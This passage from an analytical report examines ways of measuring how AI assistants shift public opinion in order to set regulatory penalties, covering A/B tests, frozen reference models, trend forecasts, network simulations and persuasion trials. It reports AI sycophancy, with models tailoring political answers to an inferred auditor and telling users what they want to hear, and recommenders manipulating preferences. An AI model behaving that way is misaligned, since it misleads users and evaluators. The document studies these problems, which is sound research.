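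Random assignment still gave a fair comparison with the feed that Facebook ran that autumn, but the critics are right that this comparison is weak evidence about the feed in ordinary times. Later changes have made the results even less current. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and researchers from the same project concede that the intervention they tested in another study "is no longer possible" there, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

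A changing control is a more serious problem when the measured gap is used to set a penalty, because the company that pays the penalty also operates the control. If a developer quietly gave the old version half of the new version's additional slant, the measured gap would fall from 0.43 to 0.21 points. Bagchi and colleagues raise the same worry about social media companies that know they are being studied, and call for consistent disclosure of major changes.

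Assistants already change without notice. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. He identified three changes in the services that left little or no trace in the interface. For example, on six days Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its ratings changed on exactly those days. After a mid-month change to Mistral's service, the average difference between its ratings on widely separated days rose to about 1 point, more than the usual difference between two companies' chatbots. To identify a control, an auditor would therefore need a record of the model, its instructions and its search tools, not just a name such as "Sonnet 5".

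### Slant in answers and shifts in opinion

Published comparisons of versions mostly test the models' answers, which is much cheaper than surveying people. Several find that newer models lean less to the left. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers put 62 questions from the Political Compass Test to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 thousands of times and found a shift to the right, though the answers remained left-libertarian. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues) found a shift in the same direction in 4,000 answers from four models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. *Changing Tunes* followed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for 36 weeks and found small shifts to the right, often when a new version came out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than the company's earlier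 models on its own test.

It would be a mistake to use such figures in the penalty formula, since an average score can hide what each user receives. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) put the same scripted conversations about abortion to two versions of xAI's Grok and scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the averages were close, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, but the two versions treated liberal users differently. When Grok 3 took a position, it matched the views of users on both sides, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7. It also took positions earlier in the conversation.

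A model's measured political lean also depends on the questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models were among the most consistently liberal in structured tests, but that every alternative model gave more liberal answers than OpenAI's in political conversations started by real users. Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models moved eight times as far to the right for a conservative Republican as to the left for a progressive Democrat. A version that scores as more neutral may therefore just be reacting differently to the tester.

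Even a perfect measure of slant would not capture how persuasive the answers are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had two versions of GPT-4o argue for assigned positions in conversations with British adults. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points relative to a control group and the March 2025 version by 11.76, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. Because the positions were assigned, a test of which side each version took would have found no difference. If an ordinary assistant became more persuasive in the same proportion, its direct effect in the running example would grow from 3 points to 4.1 without any change in slant.

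The models were instructed to persuade, so the figures do not show the effect of ordinary use. But the experiment comes closer to the evidence a penalty requires than any test of models' answers, because it asked people for their opinions. Removing a model's slant also may not reverse its effect on opinion. If people keep the views they have acquired, as they did after switching off X's algorithm, support would stay at 59% even if version 8 were perfectly neutral.

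### Adding up the changes

One repair for drift is a cumulative budget. The regulator adds up the changes since a starting date and charges the developer once the sum passes 1.5 points, instead of forgiving 1.5 points at every release. If the whole effect were measured accurately, the second of the seven releases would exceed the budget. With A/B tests, the sum grows by only 0.43 points per release, so it passes the limit at the fourth release and reaches 3 points at the seventh. The budget removes the advantage of splitting up changes, but the A/B tests still miss the spillover.

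The regulator should add the changes with their signs, so that a correction lowers the sum instead of adding to the penalty. This also keeps random error from accumulating in one direction. With 39,200 people per group, seven pairs of identical versions would produce about 2 points of false drift if the regulator added absolute values, but zero on average if it added signed changes. However, a developer could then use up its budget in one direction and deliberately slant the next release the other way to bring the sum back down, which is a form of offsetting across releases.

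Random error still grows with the number of releases. After seven, the standard error of the sum is 0.36 × √7 = 0.95 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 3-point total runs from about 1.1 to 4.9. Short tests also bias the sum downward. If only half of each direct effect appears before the next release replaces both versions, the sum is 1.5 points instead of 3, and nearly all of it would fall within the budget.

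The starting date is hard to choose fairly. A budget that began after the fourth release would ignore the first 4 of the 7 points. A regulator would also have to carry the total over when a company replaces one model line with another; otherwise a new product name would reset it.

### Keeping an old model in service

The other fix is to freeze one version and keep a random group of users on it for years. Researchers can then compare each new release directly with that version instead of adding up the results of separate tests. If the group stays on version 1, its support is 52 + 0.43 + 4 = 56.4% by the seventh release, including the full 4 points of spillover. Support among version 7 users is 59%, so the gap is 2.6 points.

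| Comparison after seven releases | Measured shift | Penalty with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True total effect | 7 points | 14 |
| Each release separately, changes under 1.5 points forgiven | 1 point each time | 0 |
| A/B tests, added up from the first release | 3 points | 6 |
| Version 1 as a frozen reference | 2.6 points | 5.1 |

The sum of A/B tests in the table includes a comparison of version 1 with no assistant, which would have required a holdout at launch. Without that comparison, the sum is also 2.6 points. The frozen model gives a more precise estimate, because the standard error stays at 0.36 points however many releases follow. But the frozen model has already shifted opinion, and the later a developer freezes it, the more of the shift the baseline includes. With version 4 as the reference, the gap would be only 1.3 points.

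Companies normally retire old models. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with its successor only because he had saved its conversations in February 2026, and by the time of the main study nobody could query it. Keeping a model available means paying for computers to run it for a reference group that, like a holdout, might need more than a million people. The developer would also have to choose between repairing newly discovered faults, which changes the reference, and leaving them, which exposes the group to known harm; few people would defend keeping a million users on the sycophantic GPT-4o for five years.

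A frozen model's knowledge also becomes outdated. Suppose a quarter of people learn about new events only from their assistant. The events that add 2 points to support in the running example would add only 1.5 in the reference group, and the gap would grow from 2.6 to 3.1 points for a reason unrelated to slant. Web search would keep the model's answers current, but they would then depend on a web that increasingly contains text from newer models.

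Users would notice that their assistant had fallen behind. If 30% of the reference group switched to an up-to-date rival with the same slant as version 7, the gap would fall to 1.8 points.

A cheaper option is to archive the old model's answers and show them to people in later experiments. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which recorded models' answers but not users' reactions, suggests showing those answers to participants in a controlled study. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so archived text would capture only about 70% of a conversation's effect. Preserving the model itself for occasional experiments would allow real conversations without keeping it in public service for years, but newer versions would already have influenced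 the participants' opinions.

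## Forecasts and simulations of opinion without AI

An analyst can also try to calculate what public opinion would have been without AI, by extending trends from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 or by simulating how people change their minds. This approach works at any level of adoption and could in principle recover the whole 7-point effect in the running example, including spillover. But the result depends on assumptions that nobody can test against a real world without AI.

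### Extending trends from before ChatGPT

Suppose pollsters asked about the policy in the running example every year until 2022, when support was 50%. A forecaster fits a line to the results and extends it to the present. If the line rises by 1 point but unrelated events added 2, the baseline is 51% instead of 52%, and the estimated effect is 59 − 51 = 8 points. With w = 2, the penalty is 16 instead of 14. A forecast of a 3-point rise would give an effect of 6 points and a penalty of 12.

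The forecast becomes less reliable each year after adoption, partly because sampling error in the old surveys slightly tilts the fitted line. With ten yearly surveys of 1,000 people each, the forecast's standard error is 1.1 points one year after the last survey, 1.7 points after five years and 2.6 after ten. These figures hold only if opinion without AI would have kept following a straight line.

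Real opinion also responds to news. Suppose each year's events move support up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and these changes last. Some of them cancel out, so the total grows with the square root of the number of years h:

standard deviation of the forecast error = 1 point × √h

After four years this is 2 points and after nine years 3 points. Even a forecaster who knew the exact level of support in 2022 would need a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side of the baseline after nine years, almost as large as the effect. An error in the slope grows faster. If the line is too steep by half a point a year, the baseline is 2 points too high after four years and 4.5 points too high after nine.

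Before 2022, forecasters could check their methods. They could use surveys up to 2014 to predict opinion in 2018, for example, and compare the prediction with the actual result. That check fails after adoption because the actual result includes AI's influence. An 8-point difference between forecast and survey could be 8 points of AI influence, or 7 points of influence and 1 of error. Past errors give some idea of the usual uncertainty, but only if recent years resemble earlier ones. (A synthetic control copes better with surprises, since the donors' later opinions reflect any events they share with the affected country.)

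Surveys can go out of date quickly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbots' influence with polls from 2019 to 2023. It left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed since the latest poll.

A forecaster could add later events to the model, such as changes in unemployment. But AI may have affected unemployment too, so the adjusted baseline could include some of AI's influence. A regulator could at least require developers to file their forecasts before a launch, so that they couldn't choose a convenient trend line afterward. This would not make the forecasts more accurate. If a forecast of 51% was wrong, penalizing an AI system for departures from it would reward the system for suppressing changes in opinion that would have happened without AI.

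### Learning how preferences move

A more detailed calculation models how individual people respond to what they see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that choose posts or videos. Such a system can increase engagement by giving people what they like, but also by shifting their preferences toward things that are easier to supply.

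In their model, a user has preferences uₜ at step t, and each item x has matching features. The user's engagement with an item is the product uₜᵀx, which is large when the item suits the user's preferences. The system shows a short list of items and the user picks one. Researchers can see the lists and the choices but not the preferences, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects them:

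probability of choosing x ∝ e^(β × uₜᵀx)

Users therefore choose items they like more often, and β sets how consistently they do so.

Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on past lists and choices. The network estimates a person's next preferences from their history, and the rule above converts the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose, so it learns how preferences change without anyone specifying the process.

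The trained network can simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. It estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the simulated user picks an item. The simulation then adds that choice to the user's history. Repeating these steps many times shows how the recommender would change people's preferences.

To decide which changes to penalize, the researchers define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two references. The first is the user's initial preferences, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. The second is how preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender. Ideally, the second reference would describe a user who could see and consider all available content, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

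The distance from a reference is the user's engagement with the chosen items minus the engagement the same items would have produced under the reference preferences. Suppose a man has come to love conspiracy videos, and his engagement with one is 8. If it would have been 1 under his natural preferences, that video adds 7 to the distance. The training objective rewards items that would suit the user under all three sets of preferences:

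score = current engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ control how strongly the two references count. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which created an incentive for a recommender to push everyone toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement over ten steps for a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement, with and without the penalty.

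| Training | Under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing items they would, on average, have disliked under their natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

These results rely on the users' true preferences, but a real developer would have only the network's estimates. Those estimates were accurate enough to identify the less manipulative of the two recommenders, but they measured the distance between actual and natural preferences poorly. For the unpenalized recommender, the true distance was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09) and the estimate was 3.53, so a penalty based on the estimate would have been less than half the correct size. For the penalized recommender, the true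 distance was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54.

This is an early result on simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues caution that it might not hold for real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Applying the method to AI assistants raises further problems. Random videos are a plausible neutral reference, but a random answer to a tax question is useless. The network also has to be trained on varied histories, and an assistant's logs contain no examples of people living without it. Finally, each simulated user interacts only with the system, not with other people, so even a perfect version would estimate only the 3-point direct effect in the running example.

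### Simulating a social network

Adding social contacts to the simulation could account for the missing spillover. In the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted from Friedkin and Johnsen, people repeatedly average their starting opinion with the opinions their contacts appear to hold. An analyst can run the model with and without AI edits and compare the results.

Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinion on abortion in a network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links. In one version, gemma-3-12b-it edited every post by a randomly chosen 60% of users, and in the other it edited none. After 100 rounds, average opinion was more favorable to abortion in the version with AI. The difference was up to 8.9 times the average shift from editing everyone's starting opinion once. Opinion moved furthest when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favored the minority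 view.

The figure of 8.9 is the maximum over many simulated populations, and it depends heavily on how stubborn people are. In a simpler case, where AI edits everyone's posts and all users are equally stubborn and exert as much influence as they receive, Tsirtsis and colleagues derive an exact formula:

long-run shift = [(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))] × one-off bias

Here s is stubbornness and 1 − m is the fraction of the way each edit moves a post toward the AI's preferred opinion. In the small network example from the beginning, s was 0.2 and each edit moved posts a tenth of the way toward 70, so the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28 ≈ 2.9. This turns a one-off bias of 2 points into a shift of 5.7. If s were 0.5, the multiplier would be about 0.9, and the network would slightly weaken the bias.

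Today's surveys measure opinion after AI has shifted it, so the analyst has to work backward to find a baseline. Suppose a survey finds an average opinion of 55.7 in that same network, and the analyst has measured the AI's edits correctly but has to guess how stubborn people are.

| Assumed stubbornness | Calculated opinion without AI | Calculated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.9 | 12.9 points |
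| 0.2 (correct) | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 0.3 | 52.4 | 3.3 points |

A small error in one assumption can therefore double the effect or cut it almost in half. Researchers could try to estimate stubbornness by observing how opinions spread, but recent data come from people who already read AI-edited posts. The model also leaves out national news and the direct effect of talking with an assistant, so an analyst would have to add both.

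### How much one conversation changes, and for how long

Experiments on individuals can estimate the direct effect for such a simulation. Some test writing assistants, which can influence users without openly arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to favor one side. Both their posts and their later survey answers moved toward that side.

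A larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, some with suggestions from a deliberately biased AI. Those who saw the suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three quarters of those who had AI help thought the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced".

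Conversations can have large immediate effects too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. GPT-4.5, for example, raised agreement with its assigned position by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

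But these effects fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support on a five-point scale rose by 0.363 points immediately and was still 0.206 points higher after five weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the resulting increase in warmth toward Republicans had disappeared a week later.

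| Trial | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | less than half |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the longest of these follow-ups, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found no sign after two weeks that the effect on moral judgments had faded. But that study had only about 50 participants, so it is weak evidence against the general pattern.

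The speed of fading matters because people use assistants repeatedly. Suppose a conversation moves a user by 0.5 points, and the user has one such conversation a month for ten years. If 40% of any remaining effect survives each month, the shift levels off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.8 points. But at that rate almost nothing would remain of a single conversation after ten months, and the 2026 trial still found 14%. If that 14% is permanent, each conversation adds 0.07 points, and 120 conversations add 8.4. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, and a ten-month follow-up is too short to determine which is closer to the truth. Later conversations may also persuade less because they repeat arguments the user already knows.

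A simulation also needs an estimate of how often such conversations happen. Chen and colleagues point out that persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it, while most experiments measure only the second step. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's real influence may depend on how often people talk with it. Since few Americans consult chatbots about elections, a simulation that assumed every user debated politics with one each week would greatly exaggerate the effect.

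Most of these trials also used AI that was deliberately slanted or told to persuade, so the figures probably exceed the effect of ordinary use. Many participants may already have used assistants for years. If so, the trials measure the effect of one more conversation, which may differ from the effect of earlier ones.

### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers can ask a language model to answer surveys in place of people, instead of writing equations for opinion change. They describe a person's age, education and politics, ask the model how that person would respond, and repeat this for thousands of profiles that together match the population. To estimate a baseline, they could ask the model how the same people would answer if AI assistants had never existed.

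The model learns how people answer from its training text, which AI increasingly influences. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Removing those posts would not be enough, because people also repeat what they have learned from assistants, much as podcast speakers picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary. In the running example, a model trained on recent text would learn about a public with 59% support. If its instructions led it to remove only half of AI's influence, it would estimate the baseline at 55.5% and the effect at 3.5 points.

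A model trained only on text from before late 2022 would avoid most of this contamination but would have no information about later events. In the running example, it might estimate support at 50%, the level before the unrelated events, which would make the effect 9 points. Researchers could give it a summary of the news since then, but journalists wrote that news in a world with AI, and some of it may describe events that AI helped cause.

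The simulated public may also share the assistant's slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families tend to shift posts in similar directions, so using another company's model may not remove the slant. If the slant adds 2 points to the simulated answers, the baseline rises from 52% to 54% and the measured effect falls from 7 points to 5. Comparing simulated answers with real surveys from before 2022 would not settle whether the simulation is slanted, because the model may have seen those results in training.

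Simulated people may be more useful for screening new AI models. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt plan to simulate conversations with each new model and run a human experiment only when the simulated results are unusual. Researchers can check this kind of simulation by having real people talk with the same model, but they cannot run such a check on a simulation of a public that has never encountered AI.

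### Replacing the AI-free world with deliberation

The same three researchers propose a different standard for judging AI's influence. They ask whether conversations with AI change people's views in the same way as a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with competing views, and take the survey again. The standard is the change between the two surveys.

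Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls with 2,460 participants in total. They assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics with their model, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so these conversations were closer to ordinary use than those in the persuasion trials.

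Individual answers about American political issues changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movement in either direction, so average opinion moved less. Across the proposals, conversations with AI tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as deliberation did, both on political issues (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel.

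The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some much more highly than others. This is some evidence for the problem of rival providers, in which removing one assistant changes little because another has the same influence.

AI and deliberation had different effects on disagreement. On the political issues, deliberation reduced the spread of opinion by 0.13 points. The spread rose by 0.11 points after conversations with AI, but this did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while AI left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear.

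In the running example, suppose a deliberative poll would raise support from 52% to 57%. If a regulator used 57% as the baseline, the gap would fall from 7 points to 2 and the penalty from 14 to 4. Assistants could then move opinion by 5 points without penalty, because informed discussion would have moved it by the same amount.

What people would have thought without AI may be the wrong standard for judging an assistant. This approach replaces it with what they would think after a careful discussion that few of them will ever have. Kroner Dale and colleagues argue that some influence is good, and that rewarding AI for leaving opinions unchanged could lead it to stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. This argument is strong for a developer who wants assistants to inform people well, but less helpful to a regulator who wants to know how much power a company has over public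 opinion, since an assistant can have enormous influence even if its views match the results of a deliberative poll.

The standard also requires someone to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, which involves judgments that a penalty on opinion change was meant to avoid. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no such process is free of bias. An assistant might also have better information than the poll's participants and deserve credit for disagreeing with them. For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat disagreement as a warning to investigate.

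The benchmark does not measure the total effect either. It compares the direction of opinion changes after a single conversation of about ten minutes, so it leaves out spillover and the effects of years of use. It also leaves out the size of the changes, because the correlation between AI's effects and those of deliberation would be perfect even if AI moved opinion on every proposal exactly twice as far.

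The polls will also need replacing as issues change, and participants in new ones will already have used assistants. Suppose deliberation brings support for the policy to 57% wherever people start. A group that had never been exposed to AI would move up 5 points from 52%, while today's public would move down 2 points from 59%. A chatbot that raises support would then match the direction of change in the first group's poll but not the second's. Using the final 57% as the standard instead of the change would avoid this contradiction only if a few days of discussion could undo any effect that years of using assistants had on participants' views.
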